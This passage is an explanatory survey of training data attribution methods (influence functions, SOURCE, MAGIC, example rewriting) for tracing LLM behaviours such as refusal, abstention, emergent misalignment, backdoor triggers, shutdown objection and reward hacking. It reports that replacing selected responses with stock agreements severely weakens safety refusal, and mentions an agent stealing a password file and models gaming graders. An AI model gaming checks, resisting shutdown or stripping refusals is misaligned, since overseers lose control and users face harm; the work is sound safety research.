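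The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in other ways. Xiao and Aranguri reran a full preference-training stage with 8% of its data removed. Rosser and Lee trained add-on parameters on a small sample of fine-tuning data, and their fine-tuned model gave usable answers only about half the time. A behaviour that is easy to filter out in one setting might not be easy to filter out in the other.

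Both successes with naturally occurring behaviour also concern whether a model refuses harmful requests. Refusals are unusually easy to trace because they share stock phrases, answer a recognisable kind of request, and replace the whole response instead of adding to it. Even so, after Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, OLMo 2 still gave harmful responses 2.86% of the time, compared with close to zero before preference training. Either the ranking missed many of the harmful pairs, or pairs that looked harmless also contributed to the behaviour.

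## Would more accurate influence scores solve the problem?

Rosser and Lee trained a model on risky financial advice and found that removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment hardly more than removing random ones. The scores may have been inaccurate, or they may have accurately estimated something other than the effect of deleting an example. In the second case, a better approximation would not help.

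### Four assumptions that language models break

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has converged to the only minimum of the average loss. It also assumes that the training data is one fixed list and that an example's weight changes only very slightly.

Developers usually stop training before the loss is flat, to save computing power or avoid overfitting. Stopping early also makes it harder to check influence scores by retraining. If researchers delete an example and then train to convergence, much of the change in the model may come from the longer training rather than the deletion.

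A large network has many minima, and the starting values and the order of the data determine which one training approaches. Near the point where training stops, the loss can curve downwards in some directions and be flat in others, and where it is flat, the curvature table H has no inverse. If the curvature in one direction is −0.1, its inverse is −10, and the formula predicts that training on an example moves the parameters along that direction the opposite way from the example's own gradient step. Practical methods therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature. These methods then add the damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

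The assumption of a fixed list of training examples fails because developers train models in stages. An investigator who pools the pretraining and fine-tuning data and applies the influence formula assumes that the final parameters are optimal for the whole pool, but fine-tuning makes a model forget some of what it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning has no fixed list at all. The formula also relies on the change in the weight given to training examples being small, which it is not when someone deletes thousands of examples at once.

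### What influence functions estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much these problems matter. They deleted one random example at a time, retrained, and split the mismatch between the influence function's prediction and the retrained network into five parts:

| Part | What the influence function does |
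|---|---|
| Warm start | Starts from the trained parameters, whereas retraining starts from the initial ones |
| Proximity | Penalises movement away from the trained parameters, through damping |
| Non-convergence | Treats the point where training stopped as the optimum |
| Linearisation | Extends a straight line from the trained parameters |
| Solver | Inverts the curvature only approximately |

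Two of the five parts, linearisation and the solver, introduce errors. The other three change what the formula estimates, and they accounted for most of the mismatch in the neural networks. All five parts were small in logistic regression, which has a single minimum and was trained to convergence.

Bae and colleagues then worked out what the formula does approximate and named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters θ that minimise

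average D(θ, θˢ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θˢ|²

Here θˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, and D measures how far the predictions on each training example have moved from those of θˢ. For a language model, minimising D amounts to training on a copy of the data in which the model's predicted probabilities replace the actual next tokens. When ε is negative, as in a deletion, the middle term decreases as the model does worse on example z.

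Influence functions therefore estimate what would happen if the finished model became slightly worse at one example while its parameters and its other predictions changed as little as possible. Bae and colleagues compared their estimates with three kinds of retraining on images of handwritten digits. The table shows the correlations:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from θˢ | PBRF |
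|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions per network, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction could arise by chance, so most of the figures in the first two columns are consistent with no relationship. The PBRF figures are far too high to be explained by chance, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52. The largest language model in the study was a two-layer Transformer.

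The researchers argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out another advantage, that the curvature correction favours influence on a specific concept over changes that disturb the model broadly. The paper uses this to choose data for steering a model's activations.

The PBRF is less suitable for emergent misalignment. Suppose some harmful advice made a model adopt a malicious character early in fine-tuning, and later examples reinforced that character. Without the early advice, training might have led to a very different model. The PBRF keeps the model close to its final state, so it can measure only how much the advice supports the character at the end of training.

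Grosse and colleagues use influence scores that approximate the PBRF. A high score for the story about the ship's computer therefore predicts only that slightly more training on that story would make the finished model more likely to object to shutdown. It does not predict whether the model would have objected if it had never been trained on the story.

### Tests on models with seven billion parameters

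Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA add-on parameters and tested whether influence scores could find examples of a known kind. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful answers with different numbers of harmless ones. They then took harmful responses from the fine-tuned model and checked how often the top-ranked training example was harmful. The results for Llama, in per cent, were:

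| Method | 50% of data harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, no curvature | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
| LiSSA (iterative curvature estimate) | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 |
| DataInf (closed-form curvature estimate) | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 |
| Activation similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Random choice would score 8% in the last column, so noise can't explain a score of 0.1%. Something systematically favoured the harmless examples. One possible cause is gradient size, a source of bias that Sindlinger and colleagues removed by rescaling their gradients. For a reply about insider trading, gradient similarity and LiSSA both ranked an explanation of linear regression first. In Mistral, the influence methods did slightly better than chance, at 10% to 21%.

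The influence methods also performed poorly on backdoors. When the data contained one trigger phrase, they ranked an example with the right trigger first in 72–73% of cases for Llama. With five triggers, the rate fell to 26–43%, while activation similarity stayed at 100%. But activation similarity was less successful at finding all the harmful examples. In the mixture with 8% harmful data, it recovered 51% of them for Llama and 16% for Mistral.

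These tests mostly measure detection, which is weak evidence about influence. Li and colleagues did run one check by fine-tuning new models on only the examples each method selected. The examples chosen by activation similarity produced more accurate models on classifying emotions and transforming sentences. All the methods did about equally well on arithmetic problems.

Their explanations for the failures are less convincing than the results. They argue that H has noticeable curvature in only a few directions, so damping makes (H + λI)⁻¹ almost the same in every direction and the correction has no effect. This would explain why LiSSA performed so much like gradient similarity, but it holds only if λ is large compared with the curvature. In a direction with curvature 10, and with λ at 0.1, the correct multiplier is about 0.1, but ignoring the curvature gives 10. The gradients of training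 examples tend to lie in high-curvature directions, because the Gauss–Newton Hessian is built from the same derivatives. LiSSA may instead have performed like gradient similarity because of the particular solver or damping used, and the tests did not include EK-FAC.

Li and colleagues also argue that influence functions rest on changes in parameters, which need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama's parameters the same distance, 0.13, yet the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to 0.48% after the harmless data and 90.95% after the harmful data. This is a good argument against measuring influence by distance alone, but the influence formula also takes the direction of the movement into account, so two movements of equal length can get very different scores.

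### Better estimates of curvature

In *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether more accurate curvature estimates give more accurate influence scores. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, so that they could compute the exact Hessian and retrain about 5,000 times per setting.

The study measured the accuracy of influence scores with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the data, add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset, and correlate the ranking of those sums with the ranking of the measured behaviour. A score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly. More accurate curvature calculations consistently gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian scored highest or about equal highest, and K-FAC, which makes the most approximations, scored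 lowest.

The next table divides the loss of accuracy between the exact Hessian and K-FAC among the approximations that lead from one to the other, for a network with eight layers:

| Approximation | After 10 passes through the data | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with Gauss–Newton | 72% | 5% |
| Ignore interactions between layers | 13% | 47% |
| Build each layer's curvature from two smaller tables (EK-FAC) | −2% | 9% |
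| Omit the re-estimated strengths (K-FAC) | 18% | 39% |

Early in training, the switch to Gauss–Newton reduced the accuracy of the scores the most, even though it accounted for only 3.5% of the numerical error in the curvature. A method can therefore approximate the curvature closely and still lose most of the scores' accuracy. All the methods also did worse in deeper networks, though the differences between them shrank as training approached convergence.

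*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) introduces ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC and refines the result iteratively. Hong and colleagues note that it improves accuracy on several kinds of network. However, it refines towards the damped Gauss–Newton result, so it cannot recover the accuracy lost in the switch to Gauss–Newton. Language models often see most of their pretraining text only once, so the left-hand column of the table might be more relevant to them, but the networks in the table are so small that they are a poor guide.

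Better curvature also does not guarantee better results on other tests. K-FAC did worst here but best in Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar experiments.

### Following the training run

Another way to improve influence scores is to drop the assumption that the model has converged and calculate how an example's effect on the parameters carries through the rest of training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called SOURCE.

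Suppose an example shifts the parameters slightly in a direction with curvature σ. If the learning rate is η, each later training step multiplies that shift by 1 − ησ, because the other data pulls the parameters back. After K steps, about e^(−ηKσ) of the shift is left. If the example pushes again and again over K steps, what remains of all its pushes adds up to

(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

The ordinary influence function uses 1/σ, the value after infinitely many steps. The table compares them for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps:

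| Curvature σ | Influence function | SOURCE | Influence function with damping of 0.1 | Share of an earlier stage's effect that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 90% |

In the shallow direction, the undamped influence function overestimates the effect tenfold because training stopped long before the parameters could move that far. Damping corrects most of this if λ is 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here. SOURCE gives a reason for choosing this value of λ, which researchers otherwise have to tune by hand.

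The last column of the table is the most relevant to unsafe behaviour. If the 100 steps are a later training stage, they erase an earlier stage's effect almost completely in the sharp direction but leave 90% of it in the shallow one. Habits from pretraining could survive safety training in this way if that training consisted almost entirely of chat, because chat data might barely constrain the directions that govern what a model does with tools.

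SOURCE divides training into segments, such as stages, and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each segment. It needs only a few saved checkpoints. Compared with EK-FAC influence functions, it takes about six times as much compute with six checkpoints, and three times as much in a version that averages the parameters within each of three segments.

In retraining tests on regression, images and text, SOURCE generally had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK or TracIn. Its advantage was clearest in two settings where influence functions should struggle. In the first, Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three passes through partly corrupted data. In the second, they trained networks in two stages, for example on digits rotated by four different angles and then on digits rotated by a fifth, and asked how removing examples from the first stage would affect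 the final network's performance on the second. The other methods had to pool the two stages. In both settings, SOURCE applied to one network usually did better than the other methods with scores averaged over ten.

All the two-stage tests used image classifiers. The largest language model was GPT-2, with 120 million parameters.

### An exact calculation for one training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids even SOURCE's approximations. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the model depends only on the weights of the examples. It then computes the exact derivative of the model's behaviour with respect to every weight, known as a metagradient, and uses this in place of the influence formula.

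MAGIC works backwards from the end of training. It first computes how the behaviour depends on the final parameters. Then, for each step, it reloads the model's state and the batch of examples, and computes how each example's weight affected the behaviour through that step and how the behaviour depends on the parameters as they were before it. Storing every state would take too much memory, so MAGIC uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that stores a few states and recomputes the others.

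Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instruction data, then repeated the fine-tuning without a random 1% of that data. MAGIC's predictions of the resulting loss on test questions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual loss, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, MAGIC's correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas EK-FAC and TRAK were off by at least a factor of ten.

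The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed up to 20% of the data, because even an exact derivative describes only small changes. The researchers chose the examples at random, but filtering removes those with the highest scores. Removing those is likely to have a larger combined effect and so make the straight-line prediction less reliable.

Tracing each target costs three to five times as much as training the model, so tracing one target through the whole training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost about $8 million to $14 million. Tracing it through fine-tuning alone would cost much less, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to cover many targets at once.

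MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change's effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth in this sense. A simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

| Repair | Problem it addresses | Cost | Largest model in a retraining test |
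|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate curvature | Errors in inverting H | Exact curvature is practical only for tiny networks | Networks of up to eight layers for 8 × 8 images |
| SOURCE | Early stopping and several stages | About six EK-FAC calculations, with six checkpoints | GPT-2, 120 million parameters |
| MAGIC | Curvature errors and non-convergence, for one fixed run | 3–5 training runs per target | Gemma-2B, add-on parameters only |

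The more accurate methods have been tested under much easier conditions than ordinary EK-FAC, the method they might replace. EK-FAC has been tested in retraining experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

### Changing what the score estimates

Other researchers have changed the quantity that an influence score estimates. Kreer and colleagues propose Bayesian influence functions, which replace the single best set of parameters with a probability distribution over many. If sets of parameters with a lower total loss are more probable, in proportion to e^(−total loss), then giving example z slightly more weight changes the average behaviour at the rate

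−Cov(φ, L(z))

The covariance measures whether the target function φ tends to be high when the loss on z is high. If the behaviour is usually strong in models that fit z well, z gets a positive score. The formula doesn't contain the Hessian H, so H doesn't need to have an inverse.

In the earlier example of fitting one value to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the distribution has a mean of 4 and a variance of ¼. The covariance between the fitted value and the loss on the 10 is −6 × ¼, or −1.5. The score is therefore 1.5, and the predicted effect of deleting the 10 is −1.5, as before. The two methods can give different results when the loss has a more complicated shape.

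Estimating the covariance for a neural network requires sampling parameter settings and computing the loss on every candidate example at each one. The random error in a correlation estimated from R independent settings is about 1/√R. If the behaviour has a correlation of only 0.01 with the loss on a training example, it takes about 10,000 settings to reduce the error to the size of the correlation. Measuring diffuse causes this way would therefore take an especially large amount of computation.

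Lee and colleagues argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example's influence changes as a model learns. For example, early in training, a sentence containing the word "houses" could help a model learn that a plural follows "two", which would make "two mice" more likely. Later, the same sentence might strengthen the rule of adding an "s", which would make "two mouses" more likely instead. If these effects were +3 and −3, a method that added them would give the sentence a score of zero, as if it were irrelevant. Separate scores for each stage would show both effects, but someone would still have to decide which one matters for the final model.

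### One model or many?

Training twice on the same data with different random choices produces different models. Ilyas and Engstrom explain that any prediction of what retraining will do therefore has two sources of error. One is the gap between the prediction and the average retrained model, which a better method can reduce. The other is the variation of individual models around that average, which no ranking of the data can predict.

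MAGIC removes the second part by fixing the random choices. This suits an investigator who wants to know why a particular model misbehaves and can reproduce its training exactly. But a developer who plans to train a new model on filtered data needs to predict the average run, so they would have to repeat the calculation for several sets of random choices.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, includes random variation in training in the attribution problem by treating a retrained model as one draw from many. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper finds that this variation accounts for much of the apparent error when influence scores fail to match leave-one-out retraining. In the SOURCE experiments, every method's accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed just one example, which is consistent with this finding.

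The spread between training runs can matter as much as the average. Suppose every model trained on a dataset gives harmful answers 5% of the time. After someone deletes some examples, nine out of ten retrained models give none, but the tenth gives them 50% of the time. The average is still 5%, so an influence score that measures the change in the average would be zero, even though the deletion has made one model in ten far more dangerous.

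### Do the methods measure one thing?

If all attribution methods estimated the same quantity with some noise, improving them should make their rankings more alike. In one test across 35 fine-tuned models, Schoenegger and Roth tried to predict which of two training examples a method would rank higher, using only another method's scores. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods from the same family. Across families, only pairings of word-search methods with separate text-embedding models exceeded 65%.

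They found almost no correlation between the full rankings produced by gradient similarity and a curvature-corrected method, yet each method predicted the other's pairwise choices well. This is part of their evidence that methods can agree on which of two examples matters more.

High accuracy on this test does not necessarily mean that the two methods give similar rankings. The test fits one weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so a perfectly reversed ranking would also count as predictable. The accuracy for a query should be close to (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a τ of either 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is near zero while accuracy is high, the methods probably agree on some queries and give nearly opposite rankings on others. Substituting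 one method for the other would then be risky, because an investigator would not know which rankings were reversed.

The researchers read the examples that each method treated as similar. BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates. Gradient and activation methods often grouped safety refusals with statements about the model's knowledge cut-off date. Both kinds of reply decline to help, so the grouping may reflect a real similarity in what they teach, but it could confuse someone searching for the source of a refusal.

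Low agreement between methods does not show which one is right, and Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to find out. But the differences between families of methods are too consistent across models and tasks to be mostly noise. The families probably measure different things, so greater precision within one would not make it agree with another.

### What an exact score would leave unsolved

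If someone could compute MAGIC's exact scores for a 7-billion-parameter model at every stage of training, this would remove the errors in curvature, the assumption of convergence and the restriction to one stage. It would help most with behaviour that has a limited number of causes in an earlier stage.

Even an exact influence score would depend on φ. If φ were poorly chosen, an exact method would correctly find the training examples that teach numbered lists, or it would account for one command in a theft but not the theft itself.

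Exact scores can also be uninformative. The correct score of each example can be zero when examples are redundant, and examples missing from the safety data have no scores.

Accurate scores would, however, make diffuse causes easier to recognise. Suppose a model complies with 7% of a certain kind of harmful request, and its developer wants to reduce that to 1%, which requires lowering the log-odds of compliance by about 2. If the scores of the top 1% of examples add up to only 0.1, deleting them should lower the rate to about 6.4%, so the developer can look for another remedy without retraining the model first. EK-FAC scores are not accurate enough for this calculation if their scale is wrong by an order of magnitude, as it was in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests. A small total could mean that the cause is either diffuse or redundant, but deleting the top-ranked examples would fail in both cases.

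## Does rewriting influential examples work where deleting them fails?

After a training example is deleted, the model may still learn the same thing from the remaining data. Rewriting the example trains the model on something different instead. In Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini, dropping the prompts about dates changed almost nothing, but replacing their responses with another model's removed the confusion. Xiao and Aranguri's label swaps were also a kind of rewriting. *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) had already proposed using influence functions to find harmful examples and relabel them instead of discarding them.

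*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, uses rewriting to investigate why deleting the top-ranked examples can do no better than deleting random ones. The ranking may have picked the wrong examples, or deletion may be a weak way to use the right ones. To find out which, the researchers kept the ranking fixed and varied what they did to the examples.

### Four changes to the same examples

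They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. Their target function φ was the average log-probability per token of short abstaining replies to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

They used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B). For each model, they ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and took 1,600, or 2.5%, from each end of the ranking. In one of the highest-scoring examples, a user asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declined because Alice is fictional. In one of the lowest-scoring examples, a user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the assistant compared them anyway in vague terms.

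The researchers then made one of four changes to the selected examples and trained the model again from the same base:

- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight in the loss
- replacing each response with a stock abstention, such as "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question"
- replacing each response with a stock agreement, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request"

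The prompts and the order of the data stayed the same. As controls, the researchers made the same changes to several random sets of 1,600 examples.

Deleting or doubling the influential examples had weak, unstable effects that were no more reliable than those of deleting or doubling random examples. Some effects were the opposite of those expected, such as abstention rising after the researchers deleted examples that were supposed to encourage it. Using 800 or 3,200 examples, or a different weight, did not produce a consistent pattern. Replacing the examples' responses could strongly raise or lower abstention, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples.

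The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers had inserted stock abstentions:

| Model | No change | Random examples | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

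Part of the gain came from abstaining more often. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68% after the change to the lowest-scoring examples. This and the other published figures imply that the model declined about 24% of answerable questions, up from 11%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%, so the model made about as many mistakes as before, although Luo and colleagues call the over-refusal minor.

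The change was still fairly specific to the target. Abstention rose most on the two kinds of question that made up most of φ. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting random examples often had a larger effect than rewriting the selected ones.

### Why both ends of the ranking worked

More weight on the highest-scoring examples should increase abstention, and more weight on the lowest-scoring should reduce it. Yet inserting abstentions at either end increased it. A formula from Koh and Liang helps to explain why. If z′ replaces the training example z, the predicted change in the target is:

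Δφ ≈ [score(z′) − score(z)] / N

Suppose the abstaining version of an example would score 10, and the original scores either 2 or −2. Deleting the original changes φ by −2/N or 2/N, while rewriting it changes φ by 8/N or 12/N. Most of the effect of rewriting comes from the new response, whose score is not in the original ranking. The formula also predicts a larger gain from rewriting the lowest-scoring examples, as happened in three of the four models.

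The formula is a linear approximation, so it may be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing 1,600 responses. But when Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores after substituting the abstentions, the scores rose sharply, and those of the lowest-scoring examples changed from negative to positive. Bayesian influence functions also gave the new responses higher scores.

The original ranking must still have contained some useful information, because rewriting random examples had much less effect. The ranking may simply have picked out prompts about unanswerable questions. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe to separate answerable from unanswerable questions and selected the examples furthest along its direction. Compared with rewriting the influence-selected examples, inserting agreements into these examples weakened abstention about as much, but inserting abstentions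 strengthened it far less.

Luo and colleagues suggest that rewriting could change the influence-selected examples more than the probe-selected ones. Many of the probe-selected examples probably contained an abstention already, so replacing it with another taught the model little. In the formula, score(z′) and score(z) would then be nearly equal. This is plausible and would be easy to check by selecting only examples that the probe rates highly but whose responses attempt an answer.

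In OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC also had larger and more lasting effects than TRAK and several simpler gradient methods. Ranking examples by the absolute value of their scores worked well too, as one would expect if most of the effect comes from the new response. The comparison did not include word search or an LLM judge, either of which might find questions like the one about Alice with much less compute.

### Safety refusal

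The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests as the target. Inserting refusals into the selected examples strengthened refusal on several benchmarks, and inserting agreements weakened it severely. Deleting or doubling those examples had little systematic effect. Inserting refusals into random examples also did little, but inserting agreements into them seriously weakened refusal. The ranking therefore had a clearer advantage over random selection for strengthening refusal than for weakening it.

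Inserting refusals into the highest-scoring examples strengthened the model's refusals but also lowered its XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Luo and colleagues interpret the drop as over-refusal and conclude that the method needs refinement before it suits safety refusal. Over-refusal is the likely explanation, but inserting agreements into the same examples also gave a score of 0.252, even though it made the model refuse less, so the score must reflect other failures as well.

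### Correcting bad advice

Abstention is an ordinary assistant habit, so it matters whether rewriting also works on a harmful trait. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on an equal mix of bad medical advice and harmless conversations, which produced emergent misalignment. Epifano chose some of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or had another model write a correct answer to the same question. With no change, 28.5% of the fine-tuned model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The other results, averaged over three training runs, were:

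| Share of bad answers changed | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice hardly helped, presumably because the other half taught much the same thing. Correcting bad answers worked better, apparently because of what the new answers said. When Epifano had 10% of the bad answers reworded without correcting them, the rate was 29.6%. Correction also worked better than deletion in a second base model and with bad financial advice. Deleting a quarter of the examples that taught a model to game its grading criteria left its cheating score unchanged, while replacing that quarter with honest answers lowered the score by 21 points out of 100.

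Attribution contributed little to this success. Epifano had first tried to find the bad advice with influence scores. The chosen method's predictions correlated with retraining results at 0.87 on the ten groups of examples used to develop it, but at −0.05 on 20 new groups. Correcting the 685 examples it ranked highest gave a misalignment rate of 25.1%. Correcting 685 random examples from the whole mixture gave 25.7%, and correcting the 685 that an LLM judge rated most harmful gave 22.3%.

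This seems to conflict with the abstention results, but the test put attribution at a disadvantage. The target was poor, since 67 of the 71 misaligned answers that defined it were replies to a single question about gender roles. Random selection was also a strong baseline because half of the mixture was bad advice. A good ranking should help more when the examples worth correcting are rare.

Removal can work if it is more precise. *TAME* (2026) describes an experiment on the same medical advice that excluded individual tokens from the loss instead of deleting whole answers. Masking the 40% of the training signal with the highest attribution scores cut misalignment in a Llama model from 8.6% to 0.4%, while masking 40% at random left it at 8.0%. Deletion may therefore have failed in Epifano's experiment partly because it removed whole examples and selected them at random.

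### A cause or a good place to intervene?

A rewritten example is new supervision. If a model had never seen an abstention during fine-tuning, 1,600 stock abstentions would still teach it to abstain, but this would not show that the original responses had caused its earlier behaviour. Luo and colleagues similarly use influence only to choose where to intervene, and do not treat the effect of rewriting as a test of the influence formula's prediction.

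In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) made small edits to influential training images so that a classifier would, for instance, mistake a car for a ship. The unedited images had not caused this mistake, but they were good places to introduce it. The results for language models were only preliminary.

Further training can also reduce misalignment without addressing its cause. Epifano took the models already trained on bad medical advice and trained them briefly on new data. Correct answers to the original questions lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%. The same amount of ordinary chat lowered it to 14.9%.

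The same distinction appears in research on editing facts inside models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, does not indicate which layer to edit to change that fact.

Rewriting can also test whether a property of the training data causes a behaviour. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edit training documents to remove a suspected property and then repeat that part of training. For instance, to test whether a model can name France's capital because "Paris" and "France" appear together in its training documents, researchers could edit those documents so that the two words no longer appear together. If the model then does worse, that is evidence that the property was a cause, though not necessarily the only one. The edit can be a few words or a whole new document, but the more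 it changes, the harder it is to tell which change mattered.

Rewriting examples as stock agreements changes too much to test whether the selected examples cause the behaviour. Replacing an abstention with a stock agreement removes the suspected cause, but it also teaches the model to comply, as the damage from random rewriting in the safety test shows. Deletion is closer to a test of cause. Its weak effect is evidence that none of the selected examples has a large effect on its own, although redundancy may have hidden a large effect that they share.

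A developer who only wants to change a behaviour may just need a good place to intervene. The abstention results support using influence scores to find that place, at least when the developer knows what the new response should be.

### Behaviour with no obvious correction

Abstention and refusal are convenient targets for rewriting because one stock reply fits almost any prompt. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most natural for behaviours with such clear targets. The transcript in which a coding agent steals a password file is much harder to correct. If the agent no longer copies the file, the later upload refers to a file that does not exist, and the recorded tool outputs no longer match the agent's actions.

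*ReCast* (2026) defines a step in a failed run as a "decisive error" if replacing that one action, keeping everything before it, and running the system again from there leads to success. A correction therefore requires a working copy of the agent's environment. It also requires finding the right step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* points out that automatic checks can often establish that a run failed, but locating the decisive error takes costly expert annotation.

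Sometimes the right correction is to stop the task. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes training data that pairs unfinished agent transcripts with a safe next action, where the agent refuses by issuing a valid command to end the task. Stopping works well when a user spreads a harmful request over several turns, none of which looks alarming alone. It works less well for the coding agent, which still has a failing test to fix. Training it to stop whenever it opens an unnecessary file could make it abandon legitimate work.

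In Google DeepMind's approach, another model supplies the whole response, so nobody has to write corrections by hand. For an agent, that model would have to redo each task in a live environment, and the developer would have to know that the model does not share the unwanted behaviour. The approach also assumes that the data contains prompts on which a different response would help. If the agent's behaviour came from examples like the neutral preference pairs that made Olmo 3 sycophantic, a person reading them one at a time would find nothing to correct.

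## Can behaviour learned by reinforcement be traced to particular attempts?

Deleting or rewriting a training example tests its effect only if the rest of the data stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the later data changes too, because the model learns from its own graded attempts, called rollouts, and each round of training changes the model that produces the next batch.

In reinforcement learning, a rollout changes the model's parameters, as any training example does, but it also changes which rollouts the model writes later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is a problem for attribution because existing methods follow only the change in the parameters, and their errors could grow with every round.

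Suppose a coding agent uses a shortcut in 1% of its rollouts, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 1.5. After ten rounds, the agent uses it 36.8% of the time. If one lucky rollout at the start had raised the initial rate to 1.1%, the final rate would be 39.1%, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points would have grown to 2.3. By the start of the tenth round, 28% of the rollouts contain the shortcut. The model would have written far fewer of these without the earlier rollouts that used it, even though the later ones look like the obvious source. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of growth "rich-get-richer". What a model learns can therefore depend on which strategies it happens to try first.

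It is also unclear what "removing a rollout" should mean. If researchers delete a rollout from the first round, the retrained model should write new rollouts for every later round. Reusing the old rollouts, some of which contain the shortcut, would train it on text it might never have produced.

### Attribution within one round

Hu and colleagues avoid the loop by studying one round at a time. The model has already written that round's rollouts, so they form a fixed list. The study uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In a game, each PPO record holds an action, the situation in which the agent took it, and an "advantage", which estimates how much better or worse the action was than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

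They proposed two target functions. If π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and Â is the advantage, the targets are:

φ_action = log π(a|s)

φ_return = average of Â(s, a) · log π(a|s)

The action target suits questions about why an agent does one particular thing. The return target stands for overall performance, since it rises when better-than-usual actions become more likely. Its average covers the actions in the current batch, so it needs no extra data. A record's score is then

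score(z) = Σ ∇φ · ∇L(z)

where L is the quantity that PPO maximises, and the sum covers the steps in the round that used the record. A positive score means that training on the record raises the target. This is TracIn, the gradient method without a Hessian, applied to a single round.

Hu and colleagues traced how an agent in a driving simulation learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the top-ranked records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage, whatever the situation. Later, they came mostly from similar traffic situations. Near the end of training, which is where an investigator with a finished model would be working, most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise.

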